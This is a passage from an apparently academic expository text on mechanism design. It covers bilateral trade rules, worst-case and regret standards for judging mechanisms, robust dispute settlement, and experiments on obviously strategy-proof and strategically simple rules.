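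The double auction's nine-dollar advantage is modest if beliefs are likely to be wrong. Suppose sellers play the equilibrium but buyers expect asks to start from 0 instead of 1/4. By the formula above, they bid $2v/3$, which is 1/12 too low. Pairs then trade only when the gap is at least 3/8, and the average gain falls to about 0.114, or 68 dollars, which is less than the posted price produces. But if sellers did not react, the double auction would still produce the larger average gain until about 59% of buyers made this mistake. Only experiments can settle how people really bid.

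Schwartz and Wen construct a strategy-proof mechanism that creates larger gains from trade than any posted price by letting payments leave a surplus instead of requiring them to balance exactly. The mediator never has to add money, but someone other than the two traders has to keep the surplus. A mediator that profits from the surplus has a reason to enlarge it.

With a posted price, the traders' incentives no longer depend on their beliefs, but the mediator's best choice of price still depends on the distribution of values. Suppose the mediator posts 1/2, but sellers' costs turn out to be uniform between 1/2 and 1. Everyone is honest and nobody loses money, but no trades happen. A price of 3/4 would have created gains of 1/32 per pair, or about 19 dollars out of a possible 25.

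The mediator needs to know much less than the full distribution. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a fixed price $\pi$ between the two medians achieves at least half of the possible gains. In any worthwhile trade, the gain $v-c$ is at most the sum of a buyer's amount, $v-\pi$, and a seller's amount, $\pi-c$, with either counted as zero if it is negative. The fixed price captures the buyer's amount whenever the seller accepts, and the seller's amount whenever the buyer accepts. Each accepts at least half the time, independently of the other, so the price captures at least half of both amounts on average. In the uniform case, both medians are 1/2, and a price of 1/2 achieves three quarters of the possible gains.

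Another possibility is to let one of the traders name the price. A seller who knows that buyers' values are uniform will name $(1+c)/2$, and the average gain is again 1/8. When costs move up to between 1/2 and 1, sellers raise their prices without the mediator having to notice the change, and the average gain is 1/32, as much as the best posted price would give. But this arrangement again relies on beliefs, in this case the seller's beliefs about buyers, and it shifts some of the gain from the buyer to the seller. At a posted price of 1/2 each side gains 37.50 dollars on average, while a seller who names the price gets 50 and leaves the buyer 25. Carroll has studied a mediator that also takes into account what traders might spend on spying on or misleading each other before the deal. Depending on the parameters, the best such a mediator can do is either to use a strategy-proof rule or to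 let one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

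## Choosing a standard for judging rules under uncertainty

A mediator that posts a price still has to choose it, often knowing only that the market could be one of several kinds. A price that works well in one kind of market may do badly in another, so the mediator needs a standard for ranking prices, and rules in general, across all the possible markets.

### Four standards and four prices

Suppose that buyers' values are uniform on $[0,1]$, as before, but that sellers may come from either of two markets. In the *ordinary* market, costs are uniform on $[0,1]$. In the *expensive* market, they are uniform on $[1/2,1]$. Let 1 again stand for 600 dollars. A posted price $\pi$ of at least 1/2 then creates an average gain, in dollars per pair, of

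$$300\,\pi(1-\pi)\ \text{(ordinary)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 300\,(\pi-\tfrac12)(1-\pi)\ \text{(expensive)}.$$

As before, the best price is 300 dollars in the ordinary market, for a gain of 75, and 450 dollars in the expensive one, for a gain of 18.75.

Write $W(M,s)$ for the result of rule $M$ in situation $s$, and $W^*(s)$ for the best result available to a mediator that knew $s$. Pavan, in *Robust Contract Design*, sets out the main standards that economists use to rank rules. Four of them matter most here:

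- *Expected performance* is $\sum_s p(s)\,W(M,s)$, where $p(s)$ is the mediator's best guess at the probability of $s$.
- The *guarantee* is $\min_s W(M,s)$, the result in the worst situation.
- The *largest regret* is $\max_s\,[W^*(s)-W(M,s)]$, which the mediator wants to keep small.
- The *competitive ratio* is $\min_s W(M,s)/W^*(s)$, the smallest fraction of the best available result.

If the mediator's best guess is that the market is ordinary with probability 0.8, the standards lead to four different prices. All figures below are in dollars except the ratio.

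| Price | Gain, ordinary | Gain, expensive | Expected | Guarantee | Largest regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 74.25 | 6.75 | **60.75** | 6.75 | 12.00 | 0.36 |
| 375 | 70.31 | 14.06 | 59.06 | 14.06 | **4.69** | 0.75 |
| 400 | 66.67 | 16.67 | 56.67 | 16.67 | 8.33 | **0.89** |
| 450 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 48.75 | **18.75** | 18.75 | 0.75 |

Each bold figure is the best that any posted price can achieve by that standard. The guarantee depends only on the expensive market, because every price does worse there. Under regret, a lost dollar counts equally in both markets, but under the ratio it counts four times as heavily in the expensive market, because there is only a quarter as much to gain there.

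To use regret or the ratio, the mediator also has to choose a benchmark. The table uses the best posted price for each market. Another option is the result of a mediator that could read values directly, which would create 100 dollars in the ordinary market and 25 in the expensive one. Against that benchmark, the price with the smallest regret falls from 375 to 300, at which nobody in the expensive market trades. This is because regret in the ordinary market is 25 at a price of 300 and higher at any other price, while regret in the expensive market can never exceed the 25 dollars that could be created there. The price with the best ratio stays at 400, because the benchmark rises by a third in both markets.

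### A dispute that may end in court

Guarantees are harder to calculate when the mediator is also unsure what the participants know. Brooks gives an example that could describe a lawsuit, a peace negotiation or bargaining in a legislature.

Two parties can split a surplus of 1 if they agree. If they don't, only a fraction $d$ of it remains, and party 1 gets a share $\theta$ of that. In a lawsuit, $1-d$ would be the legal costs and $\theta$ the share of the rest that the court awards to party 1. An agreement that gives party 1 a share $\omega$ is worth $\omega$ to party 1 and $1-\omega$ to party 2. Disagreement is worth $d\theta$ to party 1 and $d(1-\theta)$ to party 2. The mediator aims to maximize the total, so it always prefers agreement.

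The mediator knows $d$ but doesn't know how likely each $\theta$ is or what private information either party has about $\theta$. It assumes only that the parties have a common prior and play some Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A rule's guarantee is the lowest average total over all possible information and all equilibria.

If $d$ is below 1/2, the mediator can guarantee the full surplus of 1 with an equal split. Neither party can get more than $d$ from disagreement, so both prefer the split whatever they know.

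When $d$ is above 1/2, the mediator can't give both parties as much as they might hope to win. Suppose $d=0.8$, and party 1 knows whether it would win everything or nothing in court, while party 2 knows only that the two outcomes are equally likely. If party 1 would win, it won't settle for less than 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for party 2. But party 2 expects 0.4 from going to court, so it will refuse a settlement that gives party 1 that much whether or not party 1 would win. In general, party 2 will agree to a settlement that party 1 would accept in both cases only if $1-d\ge d/2$, which means that $d$ is at most 2/3.

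Even with $d=0.8$, half of these disputes could settle. If the mediator proposes 0.2 for party 1, party 1 accepts only if it would lose in court, and party 2 then gets 0.8, as much as it would win there. But a rule also has to work in harder situations, where both sides have private information.

### The proportional sharing rule

*Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods* (Brooks and Du, 2023) solves a public-goods problem that has the same structure when there are two people. Applied to the dispute, with $d$ between 1/2 and 2/3, its rule works as follows.

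Each party $i$ names a number $a_i\ge 0$. Let $S=a_1+a_2$. With probability $q(S)$ the parties settle, and party 1's share is

$$\omega=\frac{(1-d)\,a_1+d\,a_2}{a_1+a_2}.$$

Otherwise they go to court. A party that names 0 gets $d$ if they settle, which is the most it could get in court, so taking part is safe. Naming a higher number makes a settlement more likely but reduces the party's own share. With $d=0.6$, about 56% of cases settle under the best version of the rule when the numbers sum to 0.5, 84% when they sum to 1, and all of them when they sum to about 2.26 or more. Parties that name the same number split the surplus equally. If party 1 names 2 and party 2 names 1, party 1 gets about 0.47.

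The guarantee follows from a short argument. In equilibrium, neither party can gain on average by naming a slightly higher number. Take the total gain from settling, $(1-d)\,q(S)$, and add to it what each party would gain per unit by raising its own number. These additions are zero or negative on average, so the average of the sum can't exceed the average total gain. For the proportional rule the sum works out as

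$$(1-d)\,\big[q(S)+q'(S)\big]-(2d-1)\,\frac{q(S)}{S}.$$

This expression doesn't depend on the court's division $\theta$ or on how $S$ is divided between the parties, so the mediator can choose $q$ to make it equal a constant $L$ until settlement becomes certain, and at least $L$ after that. The parties then gain at least $L$ on average, whatever they know. With $d=0.6$, the highest possible $L$ is about 0.31, which brings the guaranteed total to 0.91. With $d=0.65$, the guaranteed total is only 0.76.

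The limit of 2/3 also comes from this expression. The settlement probability must start at zero so that a party can safely name 0 without knowing what the other will do. When $S$ is near zero, $q(S)$ is roughly $cS$ for some positive $c$, and the expression becomes $(2-3d)\,c$. If $d$ exceeds 2/3, this is negative, so no positive $L$ is possible.

Some quite different rule might still do better. To rule this out, Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, define the *potential* of an information structure $I$, which is a full description of what the participants might know. The potential $P(I)$ is the best result that any rule could achieve there, in its best equilibrium. If $G(M)$ is the guarantee of rule $M$, then

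$$G(M)\le P(I)\quad\text{for every } M \text{ and } I.$$

A single information structure with a low potential therefore limits the guarantee of every rule.

For the dispute, the structure looks like this. Each party privately receives a number $x_i$ that measures how weak its case is. Party 1 would win everything with probability $x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, and nothing otherwise. An agreement creates $1-d$, but it also makes it tempting for parties with slightly weaker cases to pretend that theirs are stronger, and the mediator has to leave them enough to stay honest. If the probability density of the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ is proportional to

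$$e^{S}S^{-d/(1-d)},\qquad S=x_1+x_2,$$

the cost of keeping them honest exactly cancels the gain, except at the upper end of the range of $S$. How much can the mediator gain at that upper end? There are more pairs with a larger sum, in proportion to $S$, so the total weight near zero depends on the integral of $S^{\,1-d/(1-d)}$. From $d=2/3$ upwards this integral is infinite, which means that almost all the probability can sit near zero, with almost none left at the upper end. Hardly any disputes then settle under any rule, in any equilibrium, although both parties know that settling would create more.

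When $d$ is above 2/3, therefore, the mediator can guarantee only $d$, the same as it would get by sending everyone to court. It should still try to settle cases. If $d=0.8$ and neither party knows anything about an evenly balanced case, for example, both expect 0.4 from court and will accept an equal split. But comparing rules by their guarantees gives the mediator no reason to propose that split, because every rule guarantees the same $d$.

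### When there may be very little to gain

Guarantees also stop being useful when the possible gain may be close to zero, because the worst result is then close to zero under any rule. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro faced this problem in a 1978 model of an employer who doesn't know how costly effort is to a worker. As Carroll explains, they instead judged contracts by the ratio of the employer's profit to what it would have been if the employer had known the cost. The best contract by that standard pays the worker half the output.

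Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) find a similar result for a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. In the version that Pavan presents, $q$ units are worth $V(q)=q^\sigma/\sigma$ to the buyer, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and cost the supplier $\theta q$. Only the supplier knows $\theta$. The buyer offers to pay a constant share $z$ of whatever the delivery is worth. The supplier then delivers $(z/\theta)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$ units, and the buyer's gain, as a fraction of the largest possible total gain, is

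$$\frac{(1-z)\,z^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}}{1-\sigma}.$$

This doesn't depend on $\theta$ and is largest when $z=\sigma$. With $\sigma=1/2$, the buyer pays half the value, receives a quarter of the efficient quantity, and gets half of the possible gain, whatever the supplier's cost. No other contract guarantees a larger fraction. If a contract paid a higher share for some quantities than for others, at some cost the supplier would choose a quantity that left the buyer with a smaller fraction of the possible gain.

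The fraction that the buyer can secure depends on the cost function. With costs proportional to quantity, it never falls below $1/e$, or about 37%. If costs can follow any increasing convex curve, it falls to zero as $\sigma$ approaches 1, though the best share is still within 0.12 of $\sigma$.

The leading example for regret is Guo and Shmaya's model of a regulator and a monopolist, which Pavan also describes. The regulator sees the firm's price and sales but doesn't know its costs or the demand for its product, except for the highest amount $\bar v$ that any consumer would pay. If the regulator cares only about consumers, it minimizes regret by capping the price at $\bar v/2$.

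Suppose, for example, that every consumer would pay up to $\bar v$ and the regulator caps the price at $k$. If production costs nothing, the firm charges $k$, and each consumer loses $k$ compared with what a fully informed regulator could have arranged. If production costs slightly more than $k$ per unit, the firm produces nothing, and each consumer loses almost $\bar v-k$. Lowering the cap reduces the first loss and raises the second, and the two are equal when $k=\bar v/2$.

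A regulator that values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar for consumers doesn't object to high prices in themselves, but it does object when the firm produces too little. Guo and Shmaya's best policy in this case tops up the firm's revenue to $\bar v$ per unit to encourage production. It also caps the total subsidy, because otherwise the firm might produce units that cost more than they are worth. Their formula sets the cap at about 21% of $\bar v$ times the largest quantity the market could absorb.

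### The argument from missing probabilities

The argument for judging rules by their worst case goes back to Hurwicz. In a 1972 passage that Brooks quotes, Hurwicz considers an organiser who knows which environments are possible but has no probabilities for them. This organiser can't maximise an expected value, so might maximise the worst result instead. Hurwicz assumes the lack of probabilities "for the sake of simplicity" and allows that an organiser who had them might use them. In the 1970s and 1980s economists mostly took up the version with probabilities, and Brooks says they largely ignored the version without them until the 2000s.

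One objection to judging rules by their worst case is that it is too pessimistic. Raising the posted price from 400 to 450 dollars adds about 2 dollars to the guarantee but costs more than 10 dollars in the ordinary market. A mediator that thinks the ordinary market is much more likely would give up a lot for a small gain. Brooks and Du give a starker example. Suppose one rule yields 1 in every situation, and another yields 2 in every situation except one, where it yields 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but few people would choose it if the one bad situation were far-fetched.

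Bayesians, who hold that a rational decision-maker always acts on some set of probabilities, object on more basic grounds. They appeal to the *sure-thing principle*, under which a situation where two options have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. This is one of the axioms that Leonard Savage used to justify maximising expected value.

The worst-case standard violates this principle. Suppose the mediator admits that there might be a closed market, in which no seller would accept less than 600 dollars. None of the four prices in the table would lead to a trade there, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one price to another. Yet all four now have a guarantee of zero, and a mediator that cared only about the guarantee would no longer have any reason to prefer 450 to 330. The example also shows how much depends on which situations the mediator admits. (Regret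 is unaffected in this case, since no price loses anything in a market where there is nothing to gain.)

Brooks concedes that not knowing the probabilities isn't "a super satisfying justification" for the worst-case standard. Carroll defends it on more practical grounds. People rarely maximise the worst case, Carroll argues, but they also rarely have a complete set of probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone would assign them to things like people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. Carroll treats the standard as a disciplined way of studying what rules can achieve, and would choose whichever standard gives the most insight into the problem. This is a good defence of the standard as a research method, but a weaker reason for a mediator to apply it to real disputes, where the people made worse off by its pessimism may get nothing in return.

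Carroll also notes a difficulty with mediation that takes place over time. The plan that has the best guarantee at the start may no longer have it once the mediator learns more, so a mediator that reapplies the standard at each stage may abandon its own plan.

### Chung and Ely's defence of strategy-proof auctions

Another argument is that the worst-case standard explains why sensible designers use strategy-proof rules. In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely studied a seller who has probabilities for the buyers' values but no idea what the buyers believe about each other. They showed that, under a regularity condition, no auction can guarantee such a seller more than the best strategy-proof one. Roughly, the condition is that the only lie the seller has to worry about is a buyer claiming the next lower value.

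Their proof constructs beliefs that make side bets useless. In the earlier auction, where two buyers' values of 1 or 2 match with probability 0.8, side bets let the seller collect 1.6. The best strategy-proof auction that no buyer can regret entering collects only 1.5, because high-value buyers keep the 0.1 they could gain by lying.

Chung and Ely's construction gives each buyer the beliefs of someone who knows only that their own value is at least as high as it actually is. A high-value buyer therefore correctly thinks the rival has a high value with probability 0.8. A low-value buyer thinks the rival's value is equally likely to be high or low.

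Now suppose a buyer who reports 1 wins $g$ if the rival also reports 1 and loses $g$ if the rival reports 2. The low-value buyer considers this fair. A high-value buyer who lies expects to lose $0.6g$, so $g=1/6$ is enough to cancel the gain of 0.1 from lying. The seller no longer has to leave high-value buyers anything. But low-value buyers have the odds wrong, and they win 0.1 from the seller on average. Since the two kinds of buyer are equally common, the seller gains nothing overall. Reversing the bet doesn't help either, because the seller would have to leave high-value buyers as much extra to keep them honest as it won from low-value buyers.

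There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this defence. First, Chung and Ely give an example without the regularity condition in which some auction with bets does strictly better, whatever the seller assumes about the buyers' beliefs. Second, the worst-case beliefs always conflict with a common prior. In the example, low-value buyers must be badly wrong about how often values match. Brooks and Du call the conditions for such results "quite demanding".

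### Ties and dominated rules

Tilman Börgers replied to Chung and Ely in 2017 that having the highest guarantee isn't enough to single out a rule, because another rule can do at least as well in every situation and better in some. Economists say that the second rule *dominates* the first.

For example, suppose $q$ units are worth $2\sqrt q$ to a buyer, and a supplier's cost per unit is somewhere between 1 and 2. The buyer can offer 0.5 for a quarter of a unit. The supplier accepts whatever its cost, and the buyer gains 0.5. No contract guarantees more, because trade with a supplier whose unit cost is 2 can't create more than 0.5 in total. Now suppose the buyer adds an option to deliver 0.64 units for a payment of 1. A supplier with a unit cost below about 1.28 prefers this option, and the buyer gains 0.6. A supplier with a higher cost takes the original offer, and the buyer still gains 0.5.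 Both contracts guarantee 0.5, but nobody would choose the one without the extra option.

Pavan shows that problems of this kind have a continuum of contracts with the highest guarantee, and that other contracts dominate many of them. One remedy is to choose among them by best guess. Another, from Ashwin Kambhampati, is to compare contracts in the worst situation first and break ties using less bad ones.

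Börgers's point also suggests a more ambitious auction, in which the seller learns what buyers believe and adjusts the bets accordingly. Brooks and Du answer that such an auction would need a separate option for every belief a buyer might hold, including beliefs about other buyers' beliefs. Real people couldn't be expected to use it as intended, so there would be little reason to trust predictions about the result.

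That reply works against an auction that tries to cover everything, but some extra options are simple enough for people to use. Carroll describes a voting rule by Börgers and Doug Smith that starts from a lottery in which a randomly chosen voter picks the outcome. The voters can agree on a compromise instead, but any one of them can insist on the lottery. Whatever voters want and believe, they expect to do at least as well as under the lottery alone, and sometimes better.

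### Learning from the hardest cases

Brooks and Du argue for judging rules by their worst case because, they say, the hardest situations tend to lead designers to simple rules that also work well elsewhere. Their argument doesn't depend on mediators being pessimists.

They begin with a story Roger Myerson tells about the late 1970s, when he had a computing budget of 100 dollars and spent 75 cents of it on three small auction problems. In the first two, the buyers' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if there had been no private information. In the third, the values were independent, and private information cost the seller money. Myerson built a general theory on this harder third case, and it led to familiar auctions with reserve prices. The correlated cases lead to the strange bets of Cremer and McLean.

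Brooks and Du think this was no coincidence. When people have rich information about each other, a designer can exploit it with bets that fit only that information. The designer has the most trouble when people's information tells them only how strongly they object to what the designer wants, because they can then exaggerate a little. Brooks and Du prove that the search for the highest guarantee can always be limited to rules with a matching structure. Under these rules, each participant's options form a scale from the strongest objection to the weakest, as the numbers in the dispute do, and calculating the guarantee only requires checking whether anyone would want to move one step along it.

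The result about the scale is a theorem, but it doesn't show that people will find such rules simple. Brooks and Du admit that a rule can be easy to analyse but hard to play, and that their approach hasn't yet produced the independent-values model that inspired it. They suggest treating a high guarantee as a source of ideas rather than as proof that a rule is good. A designer should look at the situation that determines the guarantee and ask whether it could really arise. If not, the designer can exclude it, for example by assuming that people know at least their own values, and calculate again. This answers much of the complaint that the standard is too pessimistic, but it again relies on the designer's judgement about what is likely, which the worst-case standard was meant to avoid.

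A designer who uses the proportional rule for disputes must also accept a lottery. When $d=0.6$ and the two numbers sum to 1, the mediator must send about 16% of pairs to court at random, even if both sides would rather settle. Brooks and Du acknowledge that people may doubt that a designer would really do this. They point out that the designer can instead divide whatever is at stake, if it is divisible, which in a lawsuit might mean settling 84% of the claims.

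The parties would also have to name numbers with no units and no obvious meaning, which Brooks lists as a weakness of the approach. The proof of the guarantee requires only that neither party would gain by naming a slightly higher number, so they don't have to find the best possible one. But people new to the rule may not manage even that, and Brooks and Du say they have no account of which kinds of complexity would stop people from learning to play.

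## Making rules that people can follow without strategic skill

People often make strategic mistakes even when honesty is their best strategy whatever the others do. In a 1987 experiment that Li (2024) reviews in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had people bid for a virtual prize. Each bidder knew what the prize was worth to them, and the winner received that amount in cash minus the price. Some groups used an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Others used a sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In both formats, a bidder can't do better than bidding up to their true value, so the price should equal the second-highest value. It did in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones, and the gap remained after 30 rounds of practice.

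Higher stakes don't prevent such mistakes. American medical graduates get their first jobs through a national match. They rank hospitals, and a version of an algorithm called *deferred acceptance* assigns the places. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for. The rest apply to their next choice, and this repeats until the rejections stop. Because acceptances are provisional, nobody loses a safer place by trying for a favourite first. In simulations, the chance that an applicant could gain from a false ranking was about 1 in 10,000, and the organisers advise everyone to be honest. Yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted a false ranking, and 23% of recent applicants did so in a paid experiment with the same algorithm. In Israel and Hungary, some applicants to degree programmes ranked a place without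 a scholarship above the same place with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

Laboratory experiments on deferred acceptance have found widely different rates of honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites one experiment in which about 72% of people were honest and another in which only 45% to 55% were. Age and life experience don't seem to help much, since parents in *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) misreported about as often as students.

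Some of these people may have understood the rules. As Li notes, several economists have suggested that applicants leave out a favourite to avoid a painful rejection. A false report here has more than one possible cause, as it did for the seller who claimed a value of 80.

### An optimal mediator in the laboratory

A few false reports may do little harm in a large match, but they can ruin a mechanism that depends on everyone being exactly willing to cooperate. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) found this when testing a mediator that theorists had designed to produce as much peace as possible.

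In one experiment, 144 people, mostly students, played in pairs to divide 100 points. Each player was either strong or weak, and only that player knew which. If the two fought, 70 points remained. A strong player won all 70 against a weak one, and players of equal strength got 35 each. In some rounds, the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In others, they reported their strength confidentially to a computer, which proposed a division or refused to mediate. Either player could reject its proposal and fight.

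The computer's program stayed on a screen in the laboratory throughout. When half the players were strong, it worked as follows:

- If both players claimed to be weak, it proposed an equal split.
- If only one claimed to be strong, it proposed 70 for that player and 30 for the other with probability 5/8, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both claimed to be strong, it proposed an equal split half the time and otherwise let them fight.

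In the best equilibrium, everyone is honest, everyone accepts, and 87.5% of pairs make peace. Equal splits for unequal pairs keep strong players unsure whether their opponent is weak. A strong player who knew the opponent was weak would fight for 70 rather than accept 50.

Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they wrote to their opponents. But pairs made peace no more often with the computer's help (55%) than without it (57%). When a third of the players were strong, the program was slightly different and theory predicted peace in 77.8% of pairs. The actual figures were 46% with the computer and 49% without it.

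The program's incentives explain much of the shortfall. If everyone else is honest and accepts, a weak player expects 43.75 points from honesty and exactly the same from claiming to be strong. A strong player who receives a proposal of 50 should think that the opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting is then worth

$$\tfrac47\cdot 35+\tfrac37\cdot 70=50,$$

which is again a tie. If a tenth of weak players lie, fighting is worth about 50.3, and the strong player should reject. Expecting other strong players to reject makes matters worse. Against them a fight will happen anyway, so accepting is worth only about 41 points even if every report is honest. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly turned down more than a third of the equal splits.

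Individual players lost little by departing from their best strategies, but the resulting fights were costly for the pair. When half the players were strong, 93% of people in the strong role and 64% of those in the weak role lost less than 5% of what they could have earned against the opponents they faced. Casella and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that people were choosing at random.

They suggest giving up some theoretical performance to make honesty and acceptance strictly better than the alternatives. If the computer stopped disguising unequal pairs, it could achieve peace in at most 80% of cases in theory, but strong players would still want to accept equal splits if a few weak players lied. Weak players would still do equally well by lying or being honest. To make honesty better for them too, the computer could refuse to mediate whenever both players claimed to be strong. A weak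 player would then expect 40 points from honesty and 35 from lying, and the theoretical rate of peace would fall to 75%. Myerson's repaired trade leaves a similar margin by using a probability of 4/5, although 5/6 would only just work. The experiment tested neither of the safer programs.

The double auction between the buyer and the seller has a similar weakness. With 1 again standing for 600 dollars, a buyer with a value of 420 dollars should bid 330 in equilibrium. A buyer who bids 270 instead loses about 7 of the 61 dollars they would have gained on average. The seller loses more, an average of 22.50 dollars, because many trades that would have benefited both of them no longer happen.

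### Reasoning about unseen moves

Li distinguishes three things that rules may require of people: reasoning about moves they can't see, planning their own later moves, and reasoning about what others believe.

The first of these separates the two auction formats in the 1987 experiment. Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the prize at 40 dollars and is considering a bid of 50. If the highest rival bid is 30, the bidder wins and pays 30 with either bid. If it is 45, only the bid of 50 wins, and the bidder loses 5 dollars. If it is 60, neither bid wins. Bidding the true value of 40 is at least as good in each case, but the bidder has to work through the cases to see this. Someone who notices only that a higher bid wins more often will bid too much.

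Suppose the price in the ascending auction has reached 30, and a bidder values the item at 40. Quitting earns nothing, while staying in until 40 may earn something and can't lose money. The worst result of bidding honestly is as good as the best result of quitting, so the bidder doesn't have to compare the two choices case by case.

In 2017 Li turned this comparison into a general test. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, wherever a participant could first depart from honesty,

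$$\min_{s_{-i}} u_i(\text{honesty},s_{-i})\;\ge\;\max_{s_{-i}} u_i(\text{deviation},s_{-i}).$$

Both the minimum and the maximum range over everything the others might do, given what has happened so far. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares honesty and the deviation against the same $s_{-i}$. Here the minimum for honesty and the maximum for the deviation may come from different cases, which makes the condition much harder to meet. The sealed auction fails it because an honest bid of 40 may earn nothing, while a bid of 50 may win at a price of 30 and earn 10.

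Li proved that these are exactly the mechanisms in which someone can recognise honesty as dominant from a partial description. Participants need to know what the mediator may ask them and which results could follow each answer. They don't need to know how the others' choices affect the result. In 2017, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction to pay television stations for giving up their broadcasting rights. To decide which stations to buy out, its software had to check for interference between stations, a problem with up to 2.7 million constraints. Few stations could verify those calculations, but each could see that it should stay in while the falling offer exceeded the value of its rights, and quit once it didn't. Participants in an AI system's mediation would often be in the same position. (Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against collusion to some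 extent, since no group can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members.)

An experiment by Li shows how much the format can matter even when participants don't pay for what they receive. Four people divided four prizes in a random order of priority. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, 93% of games ended as theory predicted. When they all submitted rankings in advance and a computer picked for them, 64% did. The second procedure is strategy-proof, but a person who ranks the prizes honestly might get the third-best one, while a person who ranks the second-best prize first might get that prize.

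### Planning later moves

This test assumes that participants can work out their own future moves, however many there are. In chess, for example, if White can force a win from some position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant there, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Yet even strong players often miss such strategies.

In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) assume that people plan only $k$ of their own later moves and can change the plan as new decisions come into view. An action passes their test if it leads to a result at least as good as any alternative, no matter what others do or what the person later does outside the plan.

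If people can plan any number of their own moves ahead (unlimited $k$), the standard is obvious strategy-proofness. If they can plan only one move ahead ($k=1$), the ascending auction still passes. A bidder with a value of 40 can plan at a price of 10 to stay in now and quit at the next step, which risks nothing and might win at a profit. At the next step the bidder makes the same plan again, which contradicts the earlier one, but the plans still produce the right behaviour. Chess passes with unlimited $k$ but fails with $k=1$. With $k=0$, people can't rely on any plan. Posted prices pass this strictest version, which Pycia and Troyan call *strong* obvious strategy-proofness, but ascending auctions fail. In the mechanisms that pass, each person has essentially one decision that matters, usually a choice from a menu.

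### Reasoning about beliefs

Mechanisms without dominant strategies can also differ in how hard they are to play. In the double auction, each trader has to guess what the other expects, what the other thinks they expect, and so on. Many people stop after a step or two of this reasoning (economists model them as level-k players), and Li doubts that inexperienced traders would reason their way to the equilibrium.

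In 2019, Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li proposed a criterion that allows only beliefs about other people's preferences. It first excludes *dominated* strategies, which some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. A mechanism is *strategically simple* if each participant, given the probabilities they assign to the others' preferences, has a strategy that is best whichever undominated strategies the others play.

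People can follow a rule that lets the seller name the price without strategic skill. The buyer's only undominated strategy is to accept prices below what the item is worth to them. A seller who has a cost of 240 dollars and thinks buyers' values are uniformly distributed can therefore settle on a price of 420 dollars without considering what buyers believe about sellers.

The midpoint double auction isn't strategically simple, because even a seller who is certain that the item is worth 420 to the buyer can't rule out a bid of 400 or a bid of 100, and the best ask is different in each case. Börgers and Li proved that in a trade like this, every strategically simple mechanism has one side either name a price from a permitted list or decline to trade, and the other side accept or refuse.

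### Testing the trade

The three ways of arranging the trade compare as follows.

| Rule | Obviously strategy-proof | Strongly so ($k=0$) | Strategically simple | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 300 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75 |
| Seller names the price | For the buyer only | For the buyer only | Yes | 75 |
| Double auction at the midpoint | No | No | No | About 84 in equilibrium |

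Suppose the posted price is 300 dollars and the buyer values the item at 420. If the buyer says yes, they gain 120 dollars if the seller also agrees and nothing otherwise. Saying no always gains them nothing, so they can see that yes is the better answer without predicting what the seller will do.

The wording of the question matters, though. Suppose the mediator asked both sides for their exact values and then arranged a trade whenever 300 lay between them. The same pairs would trade, and honesty would still be a dominant strategy, but no longer an obvious one. A buyer whose value is 420 might get no trade after reporting it honestly, and might gain 120 after reporting 360. To see that the lie doesn't help, the buyer has to notice that both reports lead to the same outcome with any given seller. A mediator that needs only a yes or a no should therefore ask only for that.

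Even under simple rules, a mistake that costs one person little can cost another a lot. A buyer with a value of 312 dollars who turns down a price of 300 loses 6 dollars on average and costs the seller 75. The posted price only makes it easier for the buyer to see that accepting is right.

### What simple rules give up

For this trade, adding the simplicity tests to strategy-proofness rules out no further mechanisms, because Hagerty and Rogerson's conditions leave only posted prices, and those pass every test. In other settings, the tests can rule out better mechanisms.

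Suppose a seller who has no use for an item wants it to go to whichever of two bidders values it more, and both values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $600. An ascending auction always does this, and the winner values the item at $400 on average. To pass the strictest test, the seller can instead offer the item to the first bidder at a fixed price and, if the first refuses, give it to the second for free. The best price is $300, and the average value falls to $375. Protecting people who can't plan even one move ahead therefore lowers the average value by about 6% in this example.

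Obviously strategy-proof rules are harder to design for matching applicants to schools. A matching is *stable* if no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching and is strategy-proof for applicants. But in 2018, Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that in general no mechanism that always produces stable matchings is obviously strategy-proof for applicants, however it orders its questions.

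Suppose Ann has top priority, and so a guaranteed place, only at school X, but she prefers Y, then Z, then X. If she honestly tries for Y first, she may end up at X, even though she might have gotten Z by trying for it first. To see that honesty is safe, Ann has to think through who else might apply where.

There are exceptions when schools' priorities don't conflict too much. For example, if every school ranks applicants by the same exam score, the mediator can let applicants choose in order of score. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses a broader condition of this kind, which economists call acyclic priorities, to build an obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance. If the schools' priorities conflict too much, the mediator has to give up either stability or obvious strategy-proofness.

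Whether simple rules are worth their drawbacks also depends on the mistakes people make under complex ones. Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak argue that a designer might sometimes gain by using complex rules that confuse people.

### Two weaker safeguards

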